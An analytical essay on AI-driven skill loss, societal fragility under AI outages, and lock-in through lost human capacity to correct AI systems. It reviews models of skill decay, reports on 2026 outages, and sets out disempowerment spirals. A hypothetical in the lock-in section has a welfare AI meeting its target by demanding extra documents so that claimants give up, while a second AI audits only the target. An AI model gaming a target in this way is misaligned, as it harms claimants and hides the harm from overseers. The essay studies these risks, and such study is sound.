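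Planned practice would be safer. A rule that people do 20% of tasks without AI left simulated people with a skill level of 0.305 instead of 0.159. Park and colleagues accurately describe this as preserving 92% more capability, but the simulated people began at about 0.8, so they still lost more than 60% of their skill. Only a 40% rule kept them above 0.5, the level Park and colleagues treat as the mark of a resilient society.

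Even the result for the 20% rule is hard to reproduce from the equations. With the baseline values, they imply that people who delegate the other 80% would eventually fall below 1%. The difference may arise because the simulations include a "scope" setting, for how many kinds of task AI can do, that appears in neither equation. It may also arise because the simulations stop after 200 steps.

How much practice people need depends on how fast they learn and forget. If ε is negligible, people can recover from a very low level only if they do more than β/(α + β) of the work themselves. That share is 37.5% at the baseline values, but only 0.2% with the rate of forgetting that Park and colleagues estimate for airline pilots and the α of 1.0 they use for that estimate. The practice rule could therefore be far too weak or far stricter than necessary.

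### How well the model fits the evidence

Each estimate of forgetting rests on a single number. For example, Park and colleagues calculated β from the 21% relative fall in unaided detection over 12 weeks in the Polish colonoscopy study. Almost any downward-sloping curve can pass through one such point. They did the same for students, pilots and people who navigate by GPS, and they acknowledge that these fits leave no data to test the model. The calculation also ignores learning, so it provides no evidence about α.

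Their larger test uses mathematics scores from PISA, an international survey of 15-year-olds, for 15 countries between 2003 and 2022. The model of skill and delegation has three adjustable numbers and accounts for 94.6% of the variation in the 102 scores. Simpler models fit slightly more closely but need 16 or 30 adjustable numbers, so they do worse under a standard statistical penalty for complexity.

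The comparison seems unfair to the simple decay model, though. An equation for how skill changes needs a starting level for each country, since Indonesian students, for example, scored far below Finnish ones in 2003. The count of three numbers leaves out those 15 starting levels, while the decay model's count includes one for each country. Much of the close fit could come from the starting levels alone, because countries with high scores tend to keep them.

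Internet adoption is also a poor measure of delegation. Teenagers with smartphones don't necessarily have a machine do their mathematics, and for most of this period few could have. Scores in richer countries may have fallen for other reasons. The average for the OECD, a group of mostly rich countries, dropped by 28 points, 17 of them between 2018 and 2022, when the pandemic closed schools. Park and colleagues point out that the decline began earlier, but don't claim to have shown its cause.

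Even a perfect fit would not test the threshold, because Park and colleagues put internet adoption directly into the equation for skill and never used the equation for delegation, which produces the threshold. They call the threshold a hypothesis and say that the evidence so far supports only the rates of decay.

Other researchers have made milder assumptions. In *Managing the Human Fallback* (2026), workers keep some skill even if they disengage completely in both of the model's periods, and those who are already as good as the AI don't get worse. In *Path Dependence under Adaptive AI Delegation* (2026), delegation pulls skill towards a fixed level that need not be zero. These models are no better tested, but they show that a complete loss of skill is an assumption. That assumption may be reasonable for a skill that newcomers never learn, but it is less plausible for experienced workers.

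### Knowledge that people share

Park and colleagues leave out how people learn from one another's discoveries. *AI, Human Cognition and Knowledge Collapse* (Acemoglu, Kong and Ozdaglar, 2026) studies this process. In its model, a good decision requires both general knowledge, such as how diseases work, and specific knowledge, such as what is wrong with one patient. A doctor who investigates a hard case learns about the patient and also adds slightly to what medicine knows. She does it for the patient and doesn't consider her tiny contribution to medical knowledge, even though that knowledge is made up of millions of such contributions.

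AI in this model supplies only the specific answer. Doctors who have it make less effort, and at first their patients do just as well or better. Meanwhile the profession learns less, and its general knowledge goes out of date as new diseases and treatments appear. With less general knowledge, a doctor gets less out of studying a case, so she makes even less effort. In simplified notation, general knowledge X changes from one period to the next according to

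1/X′ = 1/(X + kE) + s,

where X′ is its value in the next period, E is everyone's effort, k is how much that effort teaches and s is how fast the world changes.

Whether knowledge collapses depends on whether the elasticity of effort is above 4. This elasticity is roughly the percentage by which people cut their effort when the reward for it falls by 1%. Suppose the stock of knowledge is already small and then halves. Maintaining what is left takes about a quarter of the effort that the old stock required. With an elasticity of 6, the lower reward leads people to cut their effort to an eighth, so knowledge keeps shrinking. With an elasticity of 2, they cut it only by half, so knowledge grows back.

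Below that line, better AI reduces general knowledge, but there is no tipping point. Above it, there is one. Societies that start with more knowledge than the tipping point settle at a high level, and those that start with less lose it all. More accurate AI raises the tipping point, and beyond a certain accuracy every society loses all its general knowledge, however much it had at the start. People's welfare therefore rises with the accuracy of AI up to a point and then falls.

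Acemoglu and colleagues also worked out how a society might recover. A regulator would suppress the AI's recommendations entirely until people had rebuilt their knowledge, then allow recommendations of limited accuracy. This works only if the society's knowledge is still above the tipping point that exists without AI. Below it, knowledge would keep disappearing even after a total ban. The loss is much harder to reverse than in the model by Park and colleagues, where people who give up AI always recover eventually.

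However, a trap that exists without AI is hard to reconcile with history. People once had very little general knowledge, and if their effort had been this elastic, they should never have accumulated more. They did, so either effort is less elastic or people have sources of knowledge that the model omits. The world may also have changed more slowly then, which would have made a small stock of knowledge easier to maintain.

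### Objections to knowledge collapse

Nobody has measured the elasticity that the result depends on. Kallel and El Louadi (2026), in *The tragedy of the cognitive commons*, expect it to vary a lot between fields. Doctors and engineers have licences, reputations and legal duties that keep them learning, while people whose work nobody checks may stop as soon as AI gives them an answer. A threshold of four is high, since economists usually estimate that working hours respond to pay with an elasticity below 1, although people may give up studying more readily than paid work.

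Kallel and El Louadi suggest following teams that receive AI assistants at different times and counting how much their members still contribute to public knowledge. They recognise that this would measure how contributions respond to AI, which isn't quite the elasticity in the model. The study would still be worth doing. Their best evidence is that questions on Stack Overflow, a public help site for programmers, fell by about a quarter in the six months after ChatGPT's release. Programmers may have stopped working through these problems, or they may be doing so in private chats.

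In the original model, AI also adds nothing to general knowledge, an assumption that is already false in some fields. Kallel and El Louadi give the example of AlphaFold, an AI system whose predictions of protein structures are available to every biologist. Acemoglu and colleagues extend the model to allow for this. In this version, if AI generates any general knowledge without human help, a society can no longer end up with none. It may still end up with little, and more accurate personal advice still reduces what it has.

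Whether a society can relearn what AI discovered depends partly on where the knowledge is stored. Biologists could keep using a public database of protein structures after AlphaFold was gone. But if an AI learned to treat a disease and never explained how, that knowledge would be lost with the AI. AI could therefore increase what a civilization knows while reducing what its people could use without AI.

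Robbins, in *Your LLM needs a grandmother*, objects that the model contains no older specialists. Each period has a new set of identical people who learn only as much as their own decisions require. In real societies, senior doctors teach and write textbooks after they have stopped needing the knowledge themselves. Robbins compares them to grandmothers, who have helped provide for the young in every human population studied. AI's answers don't remove senior specialists' reason to teach, so these specialists would keep adding to general knowledge when beginners had stopped.

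Robbins is right that such people would remove the state of zero knowledge, for the same mathematical reason that discoveries by AI would. But a few teachers might sustain only a little knowledge, and they too must start as beginners. A specialist who is 65 in 2070 will be starting work around now. If beginners stop learning, eventually no experienced people will be left to teach them.

### When beginners lose their teachers

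*Automation, AI, and the Intergenerational Transmission of Knowledge* (Ide, 2026) models how beginners become experts by acquiring tacit knowledge, which is skill that people pass on by working together and can't fully write down. A junior banker can learn from a manual how to fill in a spreadsheet, but learns when to distrust the numbers by working with someone who already knows.

People in this model live for two periods, first as novices and then as experts. Machines can do some of the routine tasks in each expert's project, and novices do the rest. A novice who works on a project acquires exactly the skill of the expert in charge. Each working expert needs more than one novice, so the best experts train several successors and the worst train none, which raises average skill with every generation.

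Suppose machines take over more of the routine tasks. Output rises immediately, because machines are better at them. But the best experts then need fewer novices, so some novices have to learn from weaker experts. These novices become weaker experts themselves and later pass on less skill.

Ide illustrates this with a case in which the number of novices each expert needs falls from 1.7 to 1.2. Under his other assumptions, output jumps by 68%, but growth falls from about 30% per period to about 10%. After three periods the economy is slightly poorer than it would have been without the new machines. These numbers are not forecasts. The harm can occur even though every novice still has a job, so it might not show up in employment figures.

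A permanent slowdown could leave future generations much worse off than they would otherwise have been, but they would still know more than people do today. Knowledge declines only in an extreme case, when experts need fewer than one novice each on average. If every expert trained an average of 0.8 novices, the number of experts would fall by a fifth each generation, and about a tenth would be left after ten generations. If machines did all the junior work, expertise would disappear when the current experts retired. Giving up AI after that wouldn't bring it back, because in the basic model novices can learn only from experts.

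Ide also describes several ways automation could speed up learning instead. If machines save experts enough time, they can run more projects and train more novices in total. New technology can also create new work for beginners. Some routine tasks teach nothing, so automating them does no harm. AI may learn tacit skills from examples and teach them to novices directly, which would remove the bottleneck for as long as the AI was available.

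The early evidence on jobs is mixed. Ide cites one estimate that firms adopting generative AI cut junior employment by 9% compared with other firms, and another that employment of young workers fell by 16% in relative terms in the occupations most exposed to AI. A Danish study found little effect on earnings. None of these studies tracks whom young workers learn from next, which is what the theory is about.

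### Nuclear weapons and Tasmania

Weapons designers have come close to losing this kind of know-how. In *Tacit Knowledge, Weapons Design, and the Uninvention of Nuclear Weapons* (1995), the sociologists Donald MacKenzie and Graham Spinardi argued that designing a nuclear weapon takes judgement that nobody has fully written down. They thought that if everyone stopped designing and testing these weapons, later generations would have to reinvent the skill.

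Early nuclear programmes are consistent with this. The Los Alamos laboratory opened in 1943 and tested a bomb in July 1945. Soviet scientists had a detailed description of that bomb from spies by 1945, but they didn't test their copy until August 1949. Some British scientists had worked at Los Alamos, but Britain took from January 1947 to October 1952 to test its own bomb. Shortages of uranium and plutonium explain part of the delay, so these dates don't show how much of it was due to missing experience. Both countries did succeed, helped by knowing that a bomb was possible.

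The United States lost the ability to make a secret warhead material code-named Fogbank. It stopped production in 1989 and needed more in the 2000s. By then it had few records of the process, and nearly all the experienced staff had left, as the US Government Accountability Office reported in 2009. The new material didn't work properly until engineers discovered that it needed an impurity the old process had left in. The original workers hadn't known the impurity mattered, so they couldn't have written it down. The problem delayed the warheads and cost tens of millions of dollars, but the engineers solved it within a few years.

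They had advantages that an enfeebled society might lack. They were already skilled in related work, had old samples to compare with their own, and had a government willing to pay. Skilled people can often rebuild one missing piece of knowledge, but a society that had lost chemistry, engineering and the habit of experimenting all at once would find recovery much harder.

Tasmania is the best-known possible case of a whole society losing skills for thousands of years. Rising seas cut the island off from mainland Australia more than 10,000 years ago. Archaeologists find bone tools and the remains of fish meals in older sites, but both disappear between about 4,000 and 3,000 years ago. When Europeans arrived, Tasmanians had far fewer kinds of tools than Aboriginal people on the mainland.

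In *Demography and Cultural Evolution* (2004), the anthropologist Joseph Henrich attributed this to the island's small population. Most learners end up slightly worse than the expert they copy, and only a lucky few do better. A large population has enough of them to maintain or improve a difficult skill, but in a small one the skill gradually declines. This is less optimistic than Ide's assumption that novices copy experts perfectly.

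Other researchers dispute the Tasmanian evidence. People may have stopped fishing because seals and shellfish gave them more food for less work, and the anthropologist Dwight Read has argued that they had the tools their environment required. Archaeologists can't easily tell whether people forgot a skill or had no use for it. Either way, Tasmanian society survived for thousands more years, until British colonists killed or displaced most of the population. Their descendants live on the island today.

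If Henrich is right, a skill could die out even in a world of eight billion people if too few of them learn it. A few hundred people practising surgery without AI would be fewer than the Tasmanians were. But people on the Australian mainland still fished and made bone tools, and one visit could have restored the skills the Tasmanians had lost. Likewise, a country that gives up a skill today can send students abroad to learn it, unless every other country has also handed that work to AI.

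## Would a society that depends on AI collapse if the AI failed?

Relearning takes time, and people who rely on AI for food, water and electricity might not have enough of it. They would be in danger within days if those supplies stopped, even if they could learn to do the work themselves within a year. The fragility argument is that their society would collapse. It has four premises:

- Essential reliance: services that people need to stay alive cannot run without AI.
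- Broad failure: many of the AI systems behind those services can fail together and stay off for a long time.
- No fallback: nothing else can take over in time.
- No recovery: the survivors could not rebuild.

If people throughout the world relied on AI for essentials, the AI failed broadly and they had no fallback, billions might die. That would be a global catastrophe, but if the survivors could rebuild, even over several centuries, it would be a dark age of the kind that Ord does not count as an existential catastrophe. The collapse would be existential only if there were no recovery, either because everyone died or because civilization never returned.

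AI could fail even if people had kept their skills, but skill loss would leave no trained people to take over, and it may also remove the people who would rebuild. A society without a fallback is therefore less likely to recover, so multiplying the separate probabilities of having no fallback and of being unable to recover would underestimate the chance of both.

Much the same argument applies to electricity, which rich countries have depended on for about a century without collapsing. This is a reason to doubt the argument, but not a conclusive one, because grids have failed in one region or country at a time, and engineers who understood them have been there to restart them. AI would be more dangerous than electricity only if it failed more widely or left fewer people able to cope.

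### How long supplies would last

A simple calculation shows why the fallback matters so much. Suppose a country has stored S days' worth of its normal output of food. To survive, people need a share m of normal output each day, and the fallback supplies a share f. They take the difference out of storage, so the stocks last

S/(m − f) days.

Suppose a country has food stocks equal to 30 days of normal output, and its people can survive on 60% of that output. If farmers can produce 40% without AI, the stocks last 150 days. If they can produce only 10%, the stocks last 60 days. A 90-day repair would come in time in the first case but 30 days too late in the second.

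Small improvements help most when the fallback is already good. Raising it from 40% to 50% would make the stocks last 300 days instead of 150, and at 60% they would never run out. Raising it from nothing to 10% would add only ten days.

People could also retrain while they lived off the stocks. Suppose they raised the fallback by 10 percentage points every 30 days. Starting from 40%, they would reach 60% after 60 days and use up 6 days' worth of stocks. Starting from 10%, they would need 150 days and 37.5 days' worth, so a 30-day stock would run out on about day 83. The stocks they need grow with the square of the initial shortfall, so a country can't easily make up for a poor fallback by storing more.

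These numbers are invented, and real stocks vary a lot. The world's grain stocks would cover roughly three or four months of normal use, though much of that grain is in China. Hardly any country can store more than a few hours' worth of its electricity, so a fallback for the grid has to work almost immediately. The formula assumes that people ration from the first day. If everyone in the country with the 10% fallback ate normally for the first ten days, its stocks would last 52 days instead of 60.

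Repair times vary even more. Engineers usually fix software faults within hours or days, but manufacturers of the largest power transformers have recently quoted waits of two years or more. Retraining time is hard to predict, since estimates from models of relearning range from days to centuries, but training a nurse from scratch takes more than five months.

### What stopped on 3 September 2026

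AI is now common at work. Gallup's *How AI Is Changing the Way Employees Spend Time at Work* (November 2026) found that 53% of US employees used AI at least a few times a year and 16% used it daily. About a quarter of US businesses use AI, and more than 60% of computing and publishing firms do, according to Census Bureau figures in Fortune's *Goldman crunches the layoff math* (December 2026).

These figures don't measure dependence. An office worker who has a chatbot tidy up emails every day could manage without it, while a hospital could come to depend on an AI system that only three of its staff use. The number of essential services that could not run for a week without AI would be more useful to know, but it is harder to find out with a survey.

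On 3 September 2026, three leading AI services had outages at the same time. Anthropic's Claude began to fail at about 13:23 UTC and SpaceXAI's Grok at about 13:30, according to CircleID's *ChatGPT, Claude and Grok Suffer Overlapping Service Outages*. ChatGPT's trouble began at about 14:43, and OpenAI applied a fix 34 minutes later but then recorded a second period of errors. Claude had recovered by 16:16, and some Grok services were off for about three and a half hours. The recovery times come from Xinhua's *Major U.S. AI platforms hit by near-simultaneous outages* (2026). All three services therefore had faults at the same time for about half an hour, and possibly for an hour and a half. Single outages are common, but it is unusual for all three services to fail at once (Walker, *Widespread AI outage underway*, 2026).

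The companies gave different causes. OpenAI blamed a routing error, and Anthropic blamed an unspecified infrastructure problem. SpaceXAI said that its computing centre in Memphis had failed, and it apologised to other companies that use its hardware (Bell, 2026, *SpaceXAI apologizes for outage that affected Grok and other 'compute partners'*). Constantin (2026) had reported in June, in *SpaceX rented Colossus 1 to Anthropic*, that Anthropic rents SpaceX's Colossus 1 data centre for $1.25 billion a month, so Anthropic may have been one of those companies. But Xinhua found no public confirmation that the three outages had a common cause.

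Simpson (2026), in *All the AI is gone!*, passed on another theory, that all the services depended on Microsoft's Azure cloud. CircleID points out that neither Azure nor Amazon's cloud had reported a major incident, and neither had Cloudflare, which carries much of the web's traffic. Users did complain about Cloudflare from 15:12 UTC, according to Geo News' *Major AI platforms reportedly suffer widespread outages* (2026), but people whose chatbot stops working can easily blame the wrong company.

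The AI Downside's *ChatGPT, Claude and Grok Went Down at the Same Time* (2026) raises another possibility, that people who left one failed service overloaded the next. If so, rival services could fail together even if they shared no equipment, and the risk would grow as more people kept one service as a backup for another.

It's unclear whether Google's Gemini failed too. The Slovenian magazine Monitor, in *Trenutek, ko so obstali ChatGPT, Claude, Grok in Gemini* (2026), describes a Gemini outage from 14:45 to 15:15 UTC and insists that users felt it. Complaints about Gemini rose and then fell, but Google never announced an outage, according to *It's not just you; ChatGPT, Claude, and Grok are all down* (Schoon, 2026). CircleID also found no Gemini entry in Google Cloud's public incident history. Gemini may have slowed down for some people without failing.

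Programmers probably lost the most. Claude Code and OpenAI's Codex, which write software, both had trouble, and *Drei Stunden ohne ChatGPT, Claude und Grok* (Cornelißen, 2026) notes that people using such tools had no obvious alternative. But Claude's Sonnet model kept working, according to The AI Downside, and so did many sessions that people had already started. *Global AI Blackout* (Tiwari, 2026) reports that Downdetector, a website where users report faults, had more than 35,000 US reports about ChatGPT at one point. That number doesn't measure how many people lost access or how much it mattered to them.

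Simpson didn't notice the outage but heard that it had been quite disruptive inside firms that rely heavily on AI. Monitor remarked with some surprise that the world had carried on. People had a fallback, since they could write their own code or do something else for a few hours. The outage is good evidence that rival services can fail together, but weak evidence for the other premises.

Failures of single services are more frequent. Ookla, which runs Downdetector, counted the days on which an AI service drew more than ten times its median number of complaints. The total for ChatGPT, Claude, Gemini and Microsoft Copilot rose from 6 in the first quarter of 2025 to 51 in the first quarter of 2026 (Advanced Television, *AI risk surface has shifted*, 2026).

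Claude accounted for 39 of the 51 days, and the other three services for 12. Ookla calculated each service's median over the whole period from January 2025 to April 2026, and Claude's was low because it drew almost no complaints in early 2025. Part of the increase probably reflects Claude's growing popularity. Typical daily complaints about ChatGPT fell over the year. The count also leaves out how long each failure lasted, which matters most for the fragility argument.

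### November's outages

In November 2026, several disruptions hit services that people need more than chatbots. On 13 November, the US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) grounded flights across the country. Engineers at an FAA site in Arkansas had replaced old copper wire with fibre-optic cable, and the new line flooded an older system with data. Days later, a problem at JPMorgan Chase, which the bank blamed on a software bug, caused online delays at several large banks. ABC News' *US officials say recent tech outages caused by push to fix vulnerabilities* (2026) describes both, along with failures at Apple and the National Security Agency (NSA). Tangermann's *Banks and the NSA Admit That Yes, It Was AI* (2026) adds that people spent days without Microsoft's Outlook and Teams.

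AI may have contributed to these outages by working well, though they don't seem to have started with an AI system breaking down. AI now finds security flaws in software so quickly that companies are rushing out repairs, known as patches, before attackers can exploit the flaws. Forlini (2026) reported in *A failure of implementation* that a spokesperson for Senator Mark Warner's team linked botched patches to the trouble at the NSA and the banks. Bank of America had hired 1,000 contractors to join 3,000 of its own staff in patching flaws that Anthropic's Mythos model exposed.

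This explanation can't account for every failure, since the FAA's came from a cable. Jay Clayton, the Director of National Intelligence, described the failures as separate outages associated with maintenance and technical changes. Vasant Dhar, a professor of data science, told ABC News that nobody had fully explained any of them. *Are AI-driven outages the new normal?* (Mathis, 2026) quotes a journalist who thinks the cluster was probably a "lumpy coincidence".

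If patches caused the failures, organizations that share no equipment can still fail in the same week because they are all reacting to the same threat. A backup supplier doesn't help much if it is installing the same patches. Mathis also mentions a spree of panic buying, and such buying would empty a country's stocks faster than the formula predicts. Even so, engineers mostly restored the services within hours or days, and a catastrophe would require far longer failures.

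### How small weaknesses could add up

A long series of manageable problems might leave a society unable to survive a shock that it would once have absorbed. Kasirzadeh (2024), in *Two Types of AI Existential Risk*, calls this the accumulative hypothesis, in which AI causes many smaller disruptions that gradually weaken society "until a triggering event causes unrecoverable collapse". She contrasts it with the more familiar "decisive" hypothesis, in which AI causes an existential catastrophe through one abrupt, enormous event, such as a superintelligent AI taking over.

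Kasirzadeh describes four stages by which a small disturbance can change a whole system. First, the disturbance occurs, such as a bug in one AI model. It then spreads to other systems that use the model's output. Its effects grow because each failure overloads something else or feeds back to where it started. If the effects pass a critical threshold, the whole system changes abruptly.

During Italy's blackout of September 2003, power station shutdowns cut off parts of the communication network that helped to control the grid, which caused more power stations to fail, according to Buldyrev and colleagues (2010), whose work Kasirzadeh cites. Failures could feed back on each other in a similar way if grids needed AI to balance supply and demand, since AI needs electricity to run.

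To illustrate the hypothesis, Kasirzadeh imagines a 2040 in which automation has eliminated nearly 40% of pre-2025 jobs. Propaganda has made reasonable public debate almost impossible, hackers use household devices to attack power grids, and mass surveillance has worn away trust. Skill loss would fit her list of accumulating harms, though she doesn't include it. The output a country could maintain without AI could fall from 40% to 10% of normal over twenty years without anyone noticing, because nothing tested it. The country could have survived a 90-day AI failure at the start of that period but not at the end.

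The hypothesis makes the premises of broad failure and no fallback more believable, because it explains how a modest shock could cause enormous damage. It gives less support to the premise that survivors couldn't rebuild. A bridge with rusty bolts collapses more easily than a sound one, but it isn't harder to replace. Rebuilding would be harder only if the same weaknesses, such as lost skills or lost trust, also affected the survivors.

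Weaknesses also don't always accumulate, because failures can prompt people to make repairs. After a huge blackout in 2003, for example, the US introduced mandatory reliability standards for its grid. Kasirzadeh allows for temporary recoveries during the decline and leaves other researchers to locate the critical thresholds. It remains unclear whether damage from AI will build up faster than people repair it, and small public failures like September's may help by showing firms where they need a fallback.

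### Would backup AI be enough?

Using several AI providers is an obvious safeguard, but shared causes of failure matter far more than the reliability of any one service. If three services are each down 1% of the time and their failures are independent, all three will be down together for about half a minute a year. If 5% of each one's downtime comes from a cause that stops all three, the total rises to more than four hours. Customers often can't tell what their suppliers share. Ookla's data include days in October 2025 when people using AI also noticed faults in Amazon's and Microsoft's clouds.

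Four hours a year is still a nuisance rather than a catastrophe. A country would run out of food only if a shared cause kept AI off for months. A major war or an extreme solar storm might do that by destroying power supplies and data centres. Losing the few factories that make advanced chips would have a slower effect, as machines wore out and nobody could replace them. People might also shut AI down themselves if they found a dangerous flaw in all the leading models, in which case having many providers wouldn't help.

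Locally run models deal with some of these problems. Anyone can download a model whose developer has published it, and a hospital that stores a copy on its own computers can keep using it when the internet or a distant data centre fails. Simpson credits a Raspberry Pi, a hobbyist's computer about the size of a bank card, with sparing him from September's outage. A small local model may not do everything a large one does, but a fallback only has to do enough for people to get by.

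A local copy still needs electricity and working chips, and staff have to connect it to their equipment before the emergency. If every hospital keeps a copy of the same model, they all share its flaws. But local copies seriously weaken the premise that society could not recover. Even if only one copy of a model survived, people could duplicate it perfectly, whereas tacit knowledge is lost when the last expert dies. If the survivors could power one computer and it lasted long enough, they might use the model to relearn the farming, medicine and engineering skills that AI had made people forget.

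AI might also repair AI. It already finds software flaws far faster than people do, and an AI that could fix them too might end most outages before anyone noticed. November's outages are a warning about the period before then, when AI can find flaws but can't reliably fix them. Amit Shah, who runs an AI company, told Forlini that AI can find a flaw in seconds but "may not know what else breaks when you fix it". Cliff Steinhauer of the National Cybersecurity Alliance is more hopeful and expects the number of patches to peak and then fall as companies fix the underlying problems.

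Automatic repair is least useful when the failure also disables the system that makes the repairs. In October 2021, a faulty command disconnected Facebook's data centres from the internet for about six hours. It also broke the internal tools normally used to fix such problems, so some engineers had to go to the data centres in person. If AI made nearly all repairs, outages would probably become rarer, but fewer people would know how to deal with the ones that remained. Society might then be in more danger from a rare, long outage.

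### How people have recovered before

Blackouts are the closest thing to a test of sudden technological failure, and people have usually recovered from them quickly. On 14 August 2003, about 50 million people in the northeastern US and Ontario lost power. A software bug had silenced the alarms in an Ohio control room, so the operators didn't realize their grid was in trouble. Most people had power again within two days. In *Lights Out* (2012), Anderson and Bell estimated that the blackout caused about 90 extra deaths in New York City.

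Ukraine recovered even faster in December 2015, after hackers cut power to about 225,000 customers. Engineers drove to the substations and restored power by hand within hours, although their control software was still down. They could do this because the substations had manual switches and the staff knew how to use them. Kim Zetter warned in Wired (2016) that many American grids had no such manual backup. A country that automates its grid more thoroughly may have fewer outages but lose the ability to restore power by hand.

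Longer failures kill more people. After Hurricane Maria struck Puerto Rico in September 2017, some customers waited about eleven months for electricity. *Mortality in Puerto Rico after Hurricane Maria* (Kishore et al., 2018) estimated about 4,600 extra deaths by the end of that year, with a confidence interval from roughly 800 to 8,500, and attributed about a third of the deaths to delayed or interrupted medical care. Puerto Rican society did not collapse, partly because food, fuel and repair crews arrived from elsewhere. After a worldwide failure of AI, there would be no unaffected region to send such help.

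Humanity has also survived much larger disasters. The Black Death killed perhaps a third to a half of Europe's people in a few years, and European civilization continued. Luisa Rodriguez (2020) studied whether civilizational collapse would lead to extinction. She considered catastrophes that killed 50%, 90% and 99.99% of the world's population, and thought extinction within about a generation unlikely in every case. Even the worst would leave about 800,000 survivors, who could live for a while on the remaining supplies.

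Ord is also fairly optimistic that survivors could rebuild civilization. He points out that isolated peoples have independently founded civilizations at least seven times. Survivors would also have domesticated crops and animals, and they could reforge iron from old railings instead of smelting ore. Lewis Dartnell is more cautious in his essay *Out of the ashes* (2015), because people have already used up most of the coal and oil that is easy to reach. He thinks a second industrial revolution without these fuels would be very difficult, though perhaps not impossible.

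This record may be too reassuring. Europe's survivors in 1351 were mostly farmers who knew how to feed themselves, and the engineers who restored power in Ukraine had trained for the job. People who had relied on AI all their lives might starve before they learned to farm. But the people who founded the first civilizations had to invent the plough and writing themselves. If enough people survived the first few years, their descendants would have far longer to relearn the rest.

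Humanity would die out in those years only if skill loss were almost universal. About two billion people live on small farms today, many of them with little machinery. Even if nearly all of them came to rely on AI, a few regions that still farmed without it could feed themselves and later teach others. In Forster's story, too, some people who live on the surface without the Machine survive its collapse.

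Permanent collapse is more plausible if whatever stopped the AI kept doing damage. A nuclear war could destroy data centres and power grids and darken the sky for years, so that even skilled farmers would struggle to grow food. Enfeeblement could then leave no one with the skills to survive, even though it did not cause the war.

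## Could lost competence stop people correcting a bad course?

Suppose that the AI never fails. The lights stay on, food reaches the shops and hospitals treat their patients, but society is heading for a far worse future than it could have had, and people can no longer change its direction. The lock-in argument is that this could be a catastrophe even though nothing had collapsed. It depends on four premises:

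- Bad course: society is on a bad course, or a good course turns bad.
- Human correction needed: only people would correct it.
- Lost response capacity: people can no longer notice the problem, work out what to do, act, or coordinate with others.
- No relearning: they cannot regain these abilities in time.

A backup copy of the AI wouldn't help, because it would follow the same course. An AI that never broke down might even leave people less able to take over. In the simulation by Park and colleagues, people kept more skill when the AI sometimes failed.

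A course can turn bad long after people choose it. If Europeans in 1700 had built machines that enforced their laws for ever, slavery might still be legal in their colonies. Sahoo (2026) worries in *Policy myopia as a mechanism of gradual disempowerment in Post-AGI governance* that AI systems in 2050 could still be allocating resources by the values of 2026, after people's values have changed. Any list of values leaves out something that people will later recognise as important.

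The course also has to be very bad. A faulty benefits system is a serious problem for a country, but it isn't an existential catastrophe. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (Sienicki and Sienicki, 2026) describes an outcome that would be bad enough, in which humanity permanently loses both its influence over civilization's direction and any realistic way to regain it. People could be alive and prosperous throughout. Sienicki and Sienicki add that failing to recover by some date doesn't prove that people never will.

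### A welfare system nobody can audit

People usually try to stop something once it gets bad enough, and *Disempowerment spirals as a likely mechanism for existential catastrophe* (Raymond D and Cotton-Barratt, 2025) explains why they might fail. In a disempowerment spiral, a threat weakens people's capacity to respond to it, which lets it grow and weaken them further. For example, a criminal gang taking over a city intimidates witnesses and bribes the police, and each success makes the gang harder to prosecute.

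Raymond D and Cotton-Barratt divide the capacity to respond into reasoning (noticing a problem and working out what would help), implementation (carrying out the remedy) and coordination (getting people to work together on it).

Each could fail in a ministry that has an AI system run its welfare payments. Suppose the ministry tells the system to reduce the number of people who still need benefits a year after they apply. This number falls fastest when the system requires one more document from people with complicated lives, so it starts requiring one. Many of them give up, and in the ministry's figures they look the same as people who have found jobs.

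Reasoning fails first. Officials see fewer claimants and lower costs, and would discover the mistake only if someone thought to trace the people who gave up claiming. A caseworker who met claimants every day might have done so, but the ministry stopped hiring caseworkers years ago. A second AI does the annual audit, but it only checks whether the first AI met its target.

Now suppose a charity traces those people and proves what happened. The minister orders a change, but nobody at the ministry can rewrite the system, and there are no caseworkers to take over two million claims. The ministry can reason about the problem again but still can't fix it.

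A ministry with plenty of programmers and caseworkers could still fail to coordinate. If the housing, tax and health offices all use the system's assessments, they have to change their procedures at the same time, and none of them wants to go first. Claimants could put pressure on them, but each claimant received a letter about one missing document and doesn't know that thousands of others did too.

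The example becomes a spiral if the mistake itself causes the loss of capacity. The figures look so good that ministers decide they need fewer auditors, and the remaining auditors are less likely to find the mistake.

Growing dependence and declining skill can make a bad course irreversible while people still have most of their abilities. Suppose that correcting a ministry's AI system would take 40 experts today and 20% more each year, as other offices come to rely on it. The ministry has 100 experts but loses 10% of them a year. After three years it would need 69 experts and have 73. After four years it would need 83 and have 66, too few to correct the system even though about two thirds of its original experts remained.

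Raymond D and Cotton-Barratt note that this kind of weakness is usually broad. HIV itself rarely kills people, but it leaves them unable to fight off other infections. Similarly, a government that had lost the ability to audit its welfare system would probably also struggle to respond to a pandemic or a banking crisis. They suspect that most existential risks involve a spiral of this kind, but say they have no tight argument for this.

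People don't always need to understand a problem before they respond to it because, as Sienicki and Sienicki point out, automatic limits can act on a warning sign alone. The ministry could have set its system to pause whenever the share of applicants who gave up rose by half. That would have worked only if someone had thought of that warning sign in advance.

Australia's Robodebt scandal suggests that reasoning is often not the weakest of the three. From 2015 to 2019, the government used this automated scheme to claim back welfare benefits. It took people's yearly income from tax records and spread it evenly over 26 fortnights. Someone who earned A$26,000 in the first half of the year and nothing in the second appeared to have earned A$1,000 every fortnight. The scheme then treated their truthful reports of no income as false and demanded money from them.

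Government lawyers had warned in 2014 that this method was probably unlawful. The scheme went ahead anyway and wrongly pursued hundreds of thousands of people before a court case ended it. So skilled officials can fail to correct a bad course for years, even when told about it. Claimants, journalists and lawyers did eventually force a correction, helped by arithmetic that anyone could follow. An AI system that weighed thousands of factors in each decision would have been much harder for them to challenge.

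### Too expensive to leave

People may stay on a bad course because they do not know how to change it, or because they know how but would lose too much by giving up the AI that keeps them on it.

Theodore Kaczynski, who killed three people with homemade bombs in a campaign against modern technology, gave an early statement of the second obstacle in his 1995 manifesto. He thought people would let machines make more and more decisions because those decisions worked better, until society was too complex for people to run. By then, he wrote, turning the machines off "would amount to suicide". He didn't expect people to give machines power deliberately, or machines to seize it. The computer scientist Bill Joy, who considered Kaczynski's actions murderous, reprinted the passage in Wired in 2000 because he saw some merit in its reasoning.

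Kaczynski combines the two obstacles, since his future humans can neither make the decisions themselves nor safely stop the machines. But either can occur alone. Sienicki and Sienicki describe an organization that keeps its legal authority over an AI system, and physical access to it, but can't easily intervene because it has no workable alternative. They argue that people's practical ability to reverse the delegation matters, rather than their formal right to do so.

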